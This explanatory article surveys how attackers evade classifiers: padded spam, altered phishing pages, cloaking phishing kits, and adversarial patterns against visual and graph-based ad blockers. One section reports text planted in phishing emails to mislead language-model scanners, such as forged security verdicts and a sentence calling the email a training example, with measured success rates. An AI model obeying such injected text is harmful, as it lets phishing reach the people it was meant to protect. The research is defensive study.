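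Hidden text removes the main penalty in Dalvi and colleagues' game, because a spammer who can add words without the reader seeing them has no reason to stop at 20. A filter can work out what will appear on the screen and classify only that, which takes more computation. It can also treat hidden text as suspicious, but legitimate newsletters hide text too, for instance to control the inbox preview.

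### How current detectors cope with padding

Large amounts of added text still defeat some detectors. In *PhishSigma++*, Shang, Wang and colleagues (2026) padded phishing and spam emails with text from legitimate ones and tested several detectors on a collection of 29,142 messages. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 by the share of the email's body that was padding. DistilBERT and BERT are neural networks that take each word's context into account.

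| Detector | No padding | 40% padding | 80% padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpamBayes | 96.7 | 33.0 | 2.4 |
| DistilBERT | 93.7 | 74.0 | 72.8 |
| BERT | 85.8 | 70.8 | 68.5 |
| PhishSigma++ | 96.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 |

With 80% padding, SpamBayes missed nearly all the malicious mail. The neural networks held up better but still lost much of their accuracy.

PhishSigma++ relies mainly on relationships between parts of the email that padding doesn't change. For example, it compares the sender's domain with a link's domain, and a brand name in the text with the sender's address. A phisher can rewrite the message freely but still needs the victim to follow a link to a site the phisher controls, often a fake login page. Shang and colleagues retrained PhishSigma++, but not SpamBayes or the two neural networks, on the padded mail, so the comparison favours PhishSigma++. They also didn't test an attacker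 who chose domains and links to defeat it.

The high accuracy of other classifiers has fallen just as sharply under attack, though not always because they missed phishing emails. Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, trained a word-weight classifier and a DistilBERT network on emails from six public collections. They classified 98.59% and 99.04% of ordinary test emails correctly, respectively. On 275 emails altered with published attack methods, their accuracy fell to 64.00% and 63.64%. A classifier that labelled all 275 as phishing would have scored 59%.

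Most of the errors were false positives. The word-weight classifier missed 21 of the 163 phishing emails but flagged 78 of the 112 legitimate ones. DistilBERT missed 15 and flagged 85. A phisher would have gained only a little from these alterations, because both classifiers still caught about nine in ten phishing emails. The altered emails came from a different collection than the training mail, and the test included no unaltered versions of them, so some of the 35-point drop may be due to the unfamiliar mail rather than the alterations.

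### Text aimed at AI mail scanners

Some companies now use language models to judge whether a message is harmful. An attacker can therefore include text meant for the model in an email, alongside the text meant for the recipient. This exploits the same weakness as printed commands to vehicles. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared how seven systems handled such text in the same 100 phishing emails.

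Jev, made by TypeSafe AI, returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers, such as "phishing" or "legitimate", and writes no text. Meta trained Llama Guard 3 as a safety classifier. The other five systems are general-purpose models, two from OpenAI and three from the GLM family, that were prompted to give a verdict.

Jev flagged 62 of the unaltered emails. Adding a forged result from an earlier security check got about 15 of those 62 (24%) through, and combining two forgeries got 29% through. Text that gave a verdict on the email, such as a spam check marked as passed, worked far better than text that only claimed an administrator's approval, which got at most 5% through.

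Llama Guard 3 flagged 52 of the 100 unaltered emails. Adding one sentence that described the email as a training example and not a real attack made it miss 62% of those, so it caught only about 20. The same sentence had no effect on Jev, and its effect on the general-purpose models ranged from none to 28%.

These percentages count only the emails each system originally caught, so they leave out differences in basic accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra originally flagged 64 emails and missed a third of them after the combined forgery, so it still caught about 43. The GLM models originally flagged 77 to 81 and missed only 8% to 11% of them, so each still caught around 70 or more. The number of emails still caught matters more to a company choosing a scanner than the attack success rate alone.

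The percentages come from only 62 emails for Jev and 52 for Llama Guard 3, and the plausible range for Jev's 24% is 15% to 35%. But chance variation in the verdicts can't explain the effects, because neither system changed its answer when the researchers resubmitted the same email. The results also depend on the task, since the forgeries that worked for phishing didn't get any harmful chatbot requests past Jev. Li and colleagues suggest that Jev does best when there is one clear thing to check, whereas phishing has to be judged from the sender, links, urgency and tone together.

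A mail system can make forged verdicts less convincing by keeping its own security results separate from anything the sender wrote. It could also remove text that imitates those results, though some legitimate emails, such as forwarded security reports, contain such text too. Neither measure would stop the sentence about a training example, because it doesn't imitate a security result.

### What a delivered message is worth

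Spam earns so little per message that small changes in delivery can decide whether a campaign makes money. The best evidence comes from *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008). The researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its messages to point to a copy of the spammers' pharmacy site, which recorded what visitors tried to buy but took no payment.

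Over 26 days, Storm tried to deliver about 347.6 million of these pharmacy messages. Receiving mail servers accepted roughly a quarter, and later filtering removed an unknown share of those. The messages led to 10,522 visits and 28 attempted purchases worth $2,731.88. That is one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million messages, or about $7.86 per million messages.

Kanich and colleagues cite reports that sending spam through someone else's network cost up to about $80 per million messages at the time. At that price, the campaign would have cost nearly $28,000 to send, ten times what it brought in. The researchers concluded that such spam made sense only for people who could send it much more cheaply, perhaps because they ran the network themselves. The study captured only a small part of Storm's traffic, and the researchers estimated that pharmacy spam from the whole network could bring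 in about $3.5 million a year.

Suppose, for illustration, that filters stopped 99% of the messages in the study and that the campaign cost $2,000 to run. If sales rise and fall with the number of delivered messages, a small change in the filters has these effects:

| Share blocked | Messages delivered | Sales | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 1.7 million | 14 | $1,366 | −$634 |
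| 99% | 3.5 million | 28 | $2,732 | $732 |
| 98% | 7.0 million | 56 | $5,464 | $3,464 |

If the blocking rate falls from 99% to 98%, the spammer's revenue doubles and the profit nearly quintuples, while a rise to 99.5% turns the profit into a loss. Spammers therefore have a strong reason to look for better words. At $80 per million messages, even the 68,987 test messages in Lowd and Meek's most thorough search would cost only about $5.50 to send, plus the cost of keeping the test account open.

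Cutting off a spammer's access to banks stops the income even from messages that have passed every filter. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues followed spam for medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software from the link in the email to the payment, and bought some of the products to see which banks were involved. Three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the advertised goods. A spammer can replace a blocked domain name cheaply and within hours, but finding another bank willing to process the payments takes longer and costs more.

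Pressure on banks works only when victims pay by card for something they ordered. A phisher who steals passwords needs no merchant account. Shang and colleagues note that phishing aimed at companies often consists of a few emails tailored to one organisation. A single delivered email may be enough, so the phisher can afford to spend far more on each one than a pharmacy spammer who earns $7.86 per million emails.

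## Phishing pages that confused a commercial detector

A phishing email usually links to a page that imitates the login page of a bank, an email provider or another familiar company, and sends the phisher whatever the victim types. Browsers block known phishing addresses, but phishers can quickly switch to new ones, so some detectors examine how the page looks. As *A Computer Vision Approach to Visual Fraud Detection in Phishing Websites* (2026) explains, a phisher can freely change a page's address and code but has to copy the brand's appearance well enough to fool a person. A model should also be able to recognise a copy that good.

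### How a detector recognises a copied brand

Phishpedia, a research detector from 2021, takes a screenshot of a web page and looks for a logo. A neural network converts the logo into a list of numbers, which Phishpedia compares with the lists for stored logos of well-known brands. If the best match has a similarity of at least 0.83, Phishpedia checks whether the page's address belongs to that brand. For example, it flags a page that has PayPal's logo but isn't at one of PayPal's addresses.

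PhishIntention, a detector with a similar design, also reads the text in the logo and checks whether the page asks for login details. The login check prevents false alarms about pages that only mention a brand, such as a news article about PayPal. Reading the text can help the detector recognize a logo that would otherwise score too low. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fake Facebook page whose logo had a similarity of 0.78 in Phishpedia, just too low to count as a match, but 0.92 in PhishIntention.

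Ji and colleagues ran Phishpedia and PhishIntention on 451,514 phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023. Phishpedia detected 61% of them and PhishIntention 52%. On 2,500 snapshots of 100 popular legitimate sites, Phishpedia wrongly flagged 16.2% and PhishIntention none. PhishIntention's extra checks removed the false alarms but gave phishing pages more ways to evade detection.

Many of the misses required no evasion. A detector can't match a brand that isn't on its list, and it can miss a listed brand that has redesigned its logo. When the researchers added about 100 newer images to a list of roughly 3,000, Phishpedia's detection rate for brands on the list rose from 74% to 88%.

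### One hundred pages from July 2022

Apruzzese and colleagues wanted to know whether phishers deliberately evade phishing detectors. They searched the AI Incident Database, which held over 1,600 reports of AI failures, but found only two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". So they turned to a security company with a commercial phishing detector.

The company's system combines several image classifiers for tasks such as recognising logos, comparing pages and finding login forms. It blocks or allows most pages automatically and sends uncertain cases to human analysts. In July 2022, it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. That count covers only imitations of the 40 websites phishers targeted most.

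Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these screenshots until they had collected 100 that might be deliberate evasions. The rest were unlike the pages the system had trained on, but had nothing in common with adversarial examples. For instance, some companies had a new logo, and others, like Netflix, kept changing their background.

| Alteration | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
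| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Background pattern | 8 |
| Disguised login wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages had more than one alteration.

A company name in different lettering is still easy for a person to read, but the logo's similarity to the stored one can fall below the threshold. Blurring softens the edges of the letters, so the text-recognition program misreads the name or finds none. Cropping removes part of the name or logo, which leaves the program with a fragment of text and the image comparison with less to match. Phishers have used tricks like these against text-recognition software for decades.

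If a page has no logo, a system like Phishpedia has nothing to compare and never checks the address. Other alterations interfere with the search for a login form. Some phishers laid duplicate forms on top of one another, and some misspelled words that a detector might look for, writing "Passwrd" instead of "Password", for example.

Ji and colleagues tested how much such changes impair detection by altering the logos on copies of 110 brands' pages, pairing the pages with look-alike addresses, and running Phishpedia on them.

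| Change to the logo | Share of pages detected |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7% |
| Three gradient-based attacks | 58.3% to 60.9% |
| Different font | 34.7% |
| Blurring | 32.2% |
| Different colours | 17.9% |
| Logo removed | 11.4% |

In this test, blurring the logo would have helped a phisher far more than calculating gradients. But gradient-based changes are harder for people to see, and their effect depends on which model the attacker calculates them for.

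The 100 pages don't show how often phishers evade the commercial system, because the researchers sampled only pages that it was uncertain about. The sample excludes phishing pages that the system confidently passed as harmless, which would be the most successful evasions, and altered pages that it confidently blocked. Some later research describes all 9,174 pages as misses, but the system had flagged them for human review.

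A screenshot also doesn't show how someone made the page. A blurred logo could come from a deliberate guess, an optimisation program, or a careless phisher who enlarged a small picture. Apruzzese and colleagues say the only way to be sure is to ask the attacker. They think it unlikely that attackers used gradients, because simple methods work and take little effort.

Ji and colleagues are more open to the possibility that attackers carefully tuned their pages. Among 206 missed pages whose logos looked like the real ones, 190 had a similarity between 0.6 and Phishpedia's threshold of 0.83. But that range is wide and would include any imperfect copy that narrowly failed to match.

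### Alterations that people notice

A phishing page that evades a detector still has to fool its visitors. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 470 people, who judged screenshots of real and fake pages. Half saw ordinary phishing pages and recognised 51% of them as phishing. The other half saw altered ones, including some of the 100 pages from the field study, and recognised 63%. The participants all knew the study was about phishing, so they would probably do worse in everyday life.

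The altered pages from the field study therefore fooled people 37% of the time, compared with 49% for ordinary phishing pages. A phisher may still benefit from altering pages. If a detector blocks a quarter of the ordinary pages and none of the altered ones, both kinds fool about the same number of people, and if it blocks more of the ordinary pages, the altered ones fool more. This comparison assumes that the alterations caused the difference in how often people were fooled. The ordinary pages came from another collection, so the phishers who made the altered pages may just have been sloppier.

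Yuan and colleagues also made their own changes to phishing pages to evade a research detector. People recognised 85% of the pages with added typing errors as phishing, but only 50% to 56% of those with a new background, extra images at the bottom or a visible password. These last three changes made no clear difference to how often people were fooled. Misspelling "password" may therefore be one of the riskier ways for an attacker to evade a detector, because people pay more attention to text than to pictures.

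### Four perfect scores in 42 days

In 2021, the organisers of the evasion contest that had tested altered malware a year earlier added a challenge for phishing pages. Contestants received the code of ten pages and had to change it without altering how the pages looked. Seven detectors then estimated the probability that each page was phishing, and contestants scored a point for each estimate below 10%. The number of queries decided ties.

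Four teams got all 70 points. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained the organisers' records of when each team submitted its pages.

| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3 | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

Researchers often judge an attack's efficiency by how few queries it needs, and the winning attack needed the fewest. But the winners were two scientists from the security company Kaspersky who finished on the last day, while the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. If every calendar day counts as a day of work, the winners worked 84 person-days and the third-placed contestant 12. The true figures are probably lower, but nobody recorded the hours. The team with 9,982 queries appears to have automated them and may have needed relatively little human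 effort.

The public leaderboard also influenced the results. After day 12, everyone knew that winning would take fewer than 608 queries. The Kaspersky team wrote that it had considered building a copy of the detectors, which takes many queries, but changed its mind when it saw how few the leader had used. Without the leaderboard, the team might have chosen a method that took more queries but less work.

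A phisher has no such reason to save queries. Scan4You charged 15 cents to scan a file, and at that price the 288 queries that separate first place from third would cost about $43, far less than several weeks of skilled work. A phisher would have more trouble getting useful answers. The contest detectors returned a numerical score for every page, whereas someone testing the commercial system from the field study would have to subscribe to the product, put a page online and wait to see whether it appeared on a blocklist.

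The changes did not alter how the contest pages looked, so they would not have put off any victims. For the same reason, they would not fool a detector that uses only a screenshot.

### Putting a price on each change

Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, measure how hard it is to evade detection by what the phisher has to change. Their dataset has 11,055 websites, each described by 30 features scored −1 (suspicious), 0 (neutral) or 1 (legitimate). In their model, the phisher can only move a feature towards "legitimate", and a change counts as harder the longer it takes.

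| Type of feature | Examples | Cost from −1 to 0 | Cost from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Links, login form, security certificate | 1 | 2 |
| Registration and search listing | Length of registration, presence in Google | 3 | 6 |
| Infrastructure | Age of the domain, traffic, DNS records | 4 | 8 |

One unit stands for a change that a phisher can make within a day, and four units for one that takes several weeks. The minimal evasion cost of a phishing site x is then

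MEC(x) = min C(x → x′), over every x′ that the classifier labels legitimate

where C adds up the costs of all the changes that turn x into x′. A search program finds the exact minimum by trying the cheapest combinations first. Suppose a classifier would pass a site if either its certificate or its domain age looked fully legitimate. Fixing the certificate costs 2 and ageing the domain costs 8, so the minimal evasion cost is 2.

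The team trained four types of classifier, which labelled 92.7% to 96.5% of test sites correctly. They then took 300 phishing sites that all four had detected and calculated the lowest-cost evasion for each site. The median cost was 2 for every classifier, so the most accurate one was no harder to evade than the least accurate. Between 82% and 96% of the changes involved three features. For one classifier, these were where the page's links lead, the state of its security certificate, and where its form sends the data.

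Dropping most of the low-cost features helped little. The researchers trained classifiers on eight features, mostly related to infrastructure, but kept the certificate as one of them. The median evasion cost stayed at 2, and nearly all of the lowest-cost evasions began with the certificate, which anyone can get for free. Accuracy fell to between 87% and 90%.

The smaller feature set helped only when the researchers also assumed that phishers could not make infrastructure features look fully legitimate, because a short campaign leaves no time for it. Three of the classifiers then resisted all evasion by 17% to 19% of the sites. Most of these sites already had a good certificate, so the phisher had no easy change left to make. The other sites could still evade these classifiers at a median cost of 2, and every site could still evade the fourth classifier.

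Allagan and colleagues also prove that if a given share of detected sites can evade a classifier through a single change of the easiest kind, at least that share can evade it with no more effort than that change takes. They conclude that changing the type of classifier can't raise this limit. But the proof assumes that each classifier has such sites, and one that ignored the easiest features to change might have none. The stronger evidence is that the median effort needed for evasion was the same for four quite different classifiers.

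The costs measure time and difficulty, not money. The dataset dates from 2015, so the exact figures may not apply to current detectors. The calculation also assumes that a phisher can change each feature separately, although editing a real page can have side effects. Still, the time scale looks realistic, because Allagan and colleagues cite earlier research in which the median phishing campaign lasted less than 21 hours, and a change that takes weeks would be useless to most phishers.

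### Ready-made kits and harmless pages for scanners

Many phishers use a phishing kit instead of designing their own pages or evasions. A kit contains copied login pages and the software to run them and collect the stolen data. Tycoon2FA, one of the largest, cost from $120 for ten days or $350 for a month, according to Microsoft's *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026). It had about 2,000 users and accounted for roughly 62% of the phishing attempts Microsoft blocked in mid-2025, according to The Hacker News' *Europol-Led Operation Takes Down Tycoon 2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Linked to 64,000 Attacks* (2026).

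A kit can use cloaking to keep the detector from seeing the phishing page, rather than altering the logo. The kit examines each visitor, shows likely victims the fake login page, and sends suspected scanners an error message or a harmless site. The classifier may then correctly label the page it receives, but the system still misses the phishing page.

In *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild*, Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues (2026) examined the code of 1,300 phishing kits from 2020 to 2023. Of these, 600 blocked listed internet addresses, many belonging to cloud and security companies, and 439 checked how the visitor's browser identified itself. One kit turned away anyone whose internet provider had "University" in its name, which kept out researchers but also potential victims on campus networks.

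Another 284 kits, or 22%, had no evasion. *PhishParrot* (2025) cites a different analysis, in which 96.5% of 2,933 kits contained cloaking. The two studies may have sampled different kits or counted different techniques, but both found cloaking in a large majority of kits.

Phishers often copied their evasion code. Ousat and colleagues found the same set of blocking files in 126 kits. Copying saves phishers work, but it also helps defenders recognise the kits, much as a loader shared by many customers helps them recognise malware.

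Newer phishing kits filter visitors in more ways. Tycoon2FA made visitors solve constantly changing CAPTCHAs before it showed the login page, and many of its web addresses lasted only 24 to 72 hours. The security company Barracuda found CAPTCHA abuse in 43% of the phishing-kit attacks it examined in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Fake CAPTCHAs are tricking users into running malware on their own devices* (2026). *Bank Phishing Sites Show Fake 'Suspended' Pages to Evade Takedowns* (Arghire, 2026) describes more than 200 sites that show the phishing page only on a first visit. Returning visitors see a notice that the account has been suspended, so an investigator may conclude that the site is already gone.

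Phishers can also buy cloaking separately. The EvilTokens service charged $1,500 up front and $500 per renewal, according to ITPro's *Microsoft takes down ‘EvilTokens’ hacker service*. For an extra monthly fee, it also sold a tool for diverting bots. Infosecurity Magazine's *New PhaaS Platform Uses AI to Craft Phishing Lures* reports that Athena StealthRoute, which researchers found in August 2026, uses AI to write the harmless pages that scanners receive.

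PhishParrot tries to make a scanner look more like a victim by using a language model to choose a browser profile that suits the suspected target, then visiting the page with it. A detector can still miss a page it reaches if the page lacks the features that the detector compares. In *PhishGen* (2026), language models generated phishing pages that usually had the brand's name but often left out its logo, and Phishpedia flagged only 15.5% of the usable ones. *TraceScope* (2026) describes a system that interacts with a page and examines its code and behaviour as well as its appearance. The system caught 56% of phishing pages without logos, compared with at most about 12% for visual detectors.

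Some phishing kits don't use a fake login form. Help Net Security's *MadApe phishing kit steals Microsoft 365 access* (2026) describes one that shows the victim a code and sends them to Microsoft's real website to enter it. When the victim signs in there, they unknowingly give the phisher access to their account. A detector could still recognize copied branding on the page that displays the code, but it would find no password form there, and the page where the victim signs in is genuine.

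Taking pages down has a limited effect when a kit can quickly produce more. *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Outsider kit generated 700 new pages after an operation led by Google disrupted it. But phishers who rent a kit depend on its developer. *Phishing operator targeting US banks exposed by malware on his own computers* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a campaign with 818 domains aimed at customers of more than 170 American banks and credit unions. When investigators checked the domains on 25 November 2026, 67 showed a fake bank login page and 171 showed a notice that the kit's licence had expired.

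## Ad blockers that recognise advertisements by sight

A phishing page has to look like the brand it imitates, so some phishing detectors look for copied logos. Some developers hoped that ad blockers could also work by appearance, because an advertisement has to catch a person's eye and, in many countries, be recognisable as an advertisement. Here, though, the people trying to evade the classifier are mostly lawful businesses, and the classifier serves readers who would rather not see the advertisements that pay for the site.

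### Filter lists and how publishers get round them

Most ad blockers rely on filter lists, sets of rules that people write and update by hand. Ad-Shield's *Do Adblockers Use AI To Block Ads?* (2026) describes three kinds of rule. Network rules stop the browser from contacting known advertising servers, cosmetic rules hide parts of a page, and scriptlets disable features such as a demand to turn off the blocker. *Making In-Browser Perceptual Ad Blocking Practical with Deep Learning* (Din, Tigas and colleagues, 2019) reports that EasyList, the most popular list, has more than 60,000 rules.

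These rules match a page's addresses and code. A publisher can move its advertisements to a new address or rewrite the code around them without changing how the page looks, and the rule stops working until a volunteer notices and writes another. Publishers can also detect a blocker by adding a fake advertisement to the page and checking whether it is removed. About 30% of the 10,000 most visited websites used countermeasures against ad blockers, according to research cited in *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018).

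Facebook went further than most sites to evade ad blockers. It sells its own advertisements and mixes them with users' posts, so the blocker uBlock Origin looked for the word "Sponsored" that marks them. Facebook kept changing the code behind the label so that the browser still displayed "Sponsored" but a search of the code no longer found it. It also put hidden "Sponsored" labels into ordinary posts. A blocker that relied on these labels would remove those posts too, and the user would probably blame the blocker.

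### Labels that people must be able to see

Facebook can scramble the code behind an advertisement's label, but it has to keep the label visible because the US Federal Trade Commission and similar agencies elsewhere require advertisements to be clearly recognisable. Many advertising networks also display a small icon called AdChoices. Tramèr and colleagues cite studies in which the share of advertisements with this icon on 500 leading sites rose from 10% to 60% in five years. An ad blocker can look for the icon to identify advertisements, even though fewer than 27% of users understood what it meant.

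Grant Storey and colleagues built the first blocker of this kind, Ad-Highlighter, in 2017. It searches the page for the word "Sponsored", compares pictures with stored copies of the AdChoices icon, and can read text inside the pictures. AdGuard's *The future of adblocking* describes it as a proof of concept, tested on 50 websites.

Ad-Highlighter still used the page's code to find the pictures, which left it vulnerable to older tricks for evading ad blockers. Websites often reduce the number of downloads by storing several small pictures in one file and displaying only part of it. This ordinary practice made Ad-Highlighter miss the icon on CNN's site.

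Two later projects analysed the images themselves. The company behind Adblock Plus announced Sentinel, a neural network that takes a screenshot of a Facebook page and draws boxes around the advertisements. Din and colleagues built Percival into the part of the browser that prepares images for display. Percival classifies each image after the browser decodes it and before the user sees it, regardless of which code loaded it.

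Percival's model was only 1.76 megabytes and took 11 milliseconds per image. In Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, it added 178 milliseconds, or 4.55%, to the typical page. Its classifications matched hand-checked EasyList labels on 96.76% of 6,930 images. It did less well on Facebook, where it blocked 248 of 354 advertisements and 68 of 1,830 other images over 35 days of normal browsing. More than a fifth of what it blocked there was not advertising. Many of these mistakes were posts by companies about their own products, which most people would also take for advertisements.

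### Seven detectors and one reusable pattern

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether visual detection would end the contest between publishers and blockers. They attacked seven detectors, which they took from earlier projects or built themselves. Sentinel had not been released, so they trained their own version on screenshots of news sites. The table shows each detector's mistakes before any attack.

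| Detector | What it looks for | Missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image matching (Ad-Highlighter) | AdChoices icon | 3 of 41 | 3 of 824 |
| Matching by edges and corners | AdChoices icon with text | 0 of 17 | 2 of 824 |
| Text recognition (Ad-Highlighter) | AdChoices icon with text | 1 of 17 | 0 of 824 |
| Object detector | AdChoices icon in a frame | 5 of 29 | 0 of 20 |
| Large image classifier | Advertisement in a frame | 21 of 39 | 0 of 20 |
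| Percival | Large advertisement in a frame | 3 of 33 | 2 of 7 |
| Sentinel-like detector | Advertisements in a screenshot | 6 of 30 | 2 |

The rows come from different sets of images, so they don't show which detector is best. Each of the seven detectors failed every time against an alteration that people would hardly notice. Ad-Highlighter's image matching was unaffected by faint noise but failed when the icon gained up to three rows or columns of transparent pixels. The three detectors that examine frames failed when each pixel changed by at most 2 to 4 steps out of 255.

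The Sentinel-like detector was the most difficult target because nobody controls the whole screenshot. A publisher writes the page but can't alter an advertisement that comes from a network's server, and the network doesn't know what will surround its advertisement. Altering every combination of page and advertisement separately would also take far too much work. The team therefore searched for a single pattern δ that would work on many pages at once, by minimising

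Σₓ Σ_b max(conf(x ⊙ δ, b) − (τ − κ), 0)

Here x is a screenshot, x ⊙ δ is that screenshot with the pattern applied, and conf is the detector's confidence that box b contains an advertisement. The detector scores 10,647 boxes and reports those with confidence above the threshold τ, which was 0.5. The margin κ pushes the confidence safely below the threshold. With a margin of 0.1, a box at 0.7 adds 0.3 to the sum and a box at 0.3 adds nothing, so the search concentrates on the boxes that could still reveal the advertisement. The search for the stop-sign stickers also averaged over many pictures.

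The team computed the pattern from 200 screenshots and tested it on 20 others, from different websites and with different advertisements. They repeated it across each page as an almost transparent layer, which hid every advertisement the detector had previously found. The file was only 20 kilobytes, and any publisher could have used the same one.

The attack worked less well for an advertising network, which controls only its own advertisements. The researchers struggled to make one pattern for all advertisements on all sites, because the detector also relied on page layout. A pattern made only for advertisements on the BBC's site worked 95% of the time.

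Publishers could also exploit false positives. A strip at the bottom of the page made the detector report a non-existent advertisement on 19 of 20 pages. If an ad blocker then removed the strip, the publisher would know that the visitor was using one.

### A post that removes someone else's post

People with no connection to advertising could also attack the same detector. In the researchers' demonstration, a Facebook user called Jerry uploads an altered picture. The picture appears near a harmless post by another user, Tom, and causes the blocker to mark Tom's post as an advertisement and hide it.

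This works because the detector uses the whole screenshot to decide where each box goes, which normally makes it faster and more accurate but also lets Jerry's picture raise the confidence of a box that covers Tom's post. Browsers and websites normally prevent one user from changing another's content, but an ad blocker has permission to alter anything on the page. The attack would be an unreliable way to silence someone, since it affects only people who run such a blocker and see the two posts together, but a filter list would not have introduced this harm.

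Ad-Highlighter had a related problem. To test a "Sponsored" link, it simulated a click and checked where the link led. A malicious user could post a link with that title and make other people's browsers request a page of the attacker's choice. The researchers' attempt failed only because Facebook happens to route links through a checking page that Ad-Highlighter couldn't follow.

### Close to the worst case for a defender

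Tramèr and colleagues call this essentially the worst threat model for a visual classifier. Unlike a spammer facing Facebook's hidden checks, a publisher can download the ad blocker, including its model, and test it in private as often as it likes, at almost no expense. The publisher can spend days preparing a pattern, while the blocker has to decide before the page appears, on whatever computer or phone the reader has.

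The blocker also has to avoid both missing advertisements and hiding other content. Even if it could tell that someone had altered an image, it wouldn't know whether the image was a disguised advertisement, which it should hide, or a decoy, which it should leave alone. Programs that solve CAPTCHAs read distorted text quite well, but CAPTCHA designers can't examine those programs in advance.

Din and colleagues replied that Percival's small size makes up for some of this. They trained a replacement model in nine minutes, and it correctly classified all the altered images that had fooled the original. If browsers downloaded a new model often enough, publishers would have to keep finding new alterations.

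Those particular images didn't transfer to the new model, but the test doesn't show that the model was harder to attack, because nobody tried to attack it directly. A publisher can download each update as soon as users do, and computing a new pattern takes less work than training a model. Frequent updates would still make more work for the publisher, especially if different users had different models.

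Din and colleagues also point out, correctly, that one image cannot make Percival block another, because Percival examines each image separately. The demonstration with Jerry and Tom used the screenshot detector. The transparent layer doesn't affect Percival either, because Percival receives each image before the browser adds anything on top. An advertising network can still evade Percival by altering the advertisement itself.

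### Attacking the structure of a page

A blocker can also learn from how a page loads. *AdGraph*, by Iqbal, Snyder and colleagues, describes a blocker that records in a graph which scripts create which parts of the page and which of them request files from other servers. It calculates 65 features for each request, some about the web address and others about the request's place in the graph. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then classifies the request.

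A publisher has to change real parts of the page, because it can't add faint noise to a web address. Afterwards the page must look the same and the advertisement must still load. *Eluding ML-based Adblockers With Actionable Adversarial Examples* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack called A4, designed to meet these constraints. A4 may add elements to a page but never remove any, and it may disguise parts of an address if the advertiser's server can translate the address back.

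A random forest has no gradient, so A4 calculates its changes on a substitute neural network. In each round, A4 calculates a change to 19 features, rounds the values to ones that a real page could have, edits the page, loads it and measures all the features again. Measuring again catches side effects, such as a change in the average number of connections in the graph when A4 adds elements to raise one count. If AdGraph still detects the advertisement, A4 starts another round from the corrected values.

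| Attack on AdGraph | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Gradient steps that ignore the constraint | 0% |
| Random changes that respect it | 32.7% |
| A4, one round only | 33.0% |
| A4, page structure only | 58.6% |
| A4, web addresses only | 65.7% |
| A4, all 19 features | 81.2% |

The first row is zero because no possible page could have the calculated values. With only a third of the training data, A4 still succeeded 73.1% of the time. An earlier version, described in *A4* (2020), changed seven features and evaded AdGraph for 857 of 1,430 requests, or 59.9%.

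The 81.2% covers only advertisements written directly into the page, which were about 60% of those AdGraph detected. If AdGraph still blocked all the others, the attack would get roughly half of the detected advertisements past it. The attack took an average of 882 seconds per advertisement, so a publisher would have to prepare pages in advance. That is easy for an old article but awkward for a news site's front page, which might change before the calculation finished.

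In *WebGraph*, Siby, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) tried to detect trackers by behaviour that is harder to give up, such as storing an identifier in the browser or sharing it with another company. Attackers succeeded almost every time against AdGraph but only about 8% of the time against WebGraph. An advertisement that tracked nobody might escape detection, but it would be worth less to advertisers who pay for targeting.

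### Lawful attackers with steady revenue

Publishers have far more to gain than most of the attackers described so far. Zhu and colleagues cite a projection that ad blocking would cost publishers between $16 billion and $78 billion in 2020. The range is too wide to be a very useful estimate, but even the low end would pay for a lot of engineering. Publishers also benefit from partial success, because every extra advertisement displayed can earn money. They don't risk prison for trying, and can openly hire a company such as Ad-Shield to do the work.

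A publisher that obeys the law can't simply remove an advertisement's label, as a phisher can remove a logo, but it can add nearly invisible patterns, because people still see the same label. Tramèr and colleagues argue that their attacks break no existing rules on deceptive advertising.

Publishers also have a reason not to annoy their readers, but it doesn't always restrain them. Facebook's decoys were meant to break the site for people with blockers. GoogleWatchBlog's *YouTube* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that YouTube can't lose by pressuring these users, because some will watch the advertisements, some will pay for a subscription, and those who leave were costing it money without bringing any in. This argument fits a platform with few substitutes and yearly revenue above $40 billion, but a small news site could lose readers who would have recommended or linked to its articles.

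Heavier advertising can also lead people to start using ad blockers. *YouTube viewers report aggressive new ad surge* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes complaints about three advertisements in a row, up from two, and says many viewers were considering a subscription or an ad blocker. YouTube's paid tier has reached 150 million subscribers, according to TechRadar's *YouTube Premium celebrates a record 150 million subscribers*.

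Volunteers write many of the filter rules, and the companies that make ad blockers are tiny compared with Google or Facebook. Both benefit from sharing, because when one person finds a working rule, everyone who uses the list gets it.

### What blockers actually use in 2026

No widely used ad blocker appears to rely on a visual classifier. Ad-Shield reports that blockers still run on filter lists and that several attempts to replace the lists proved impractical. eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus, trained a model on page structure in 2021 and 2022, but the model used too much memory and battery power. Brave tried a graph of page elements, but each major browser update threatened to break it. Ad-Shield has an interest in how publishers see blockers, but its account here matches one blocker company's description of its own work.

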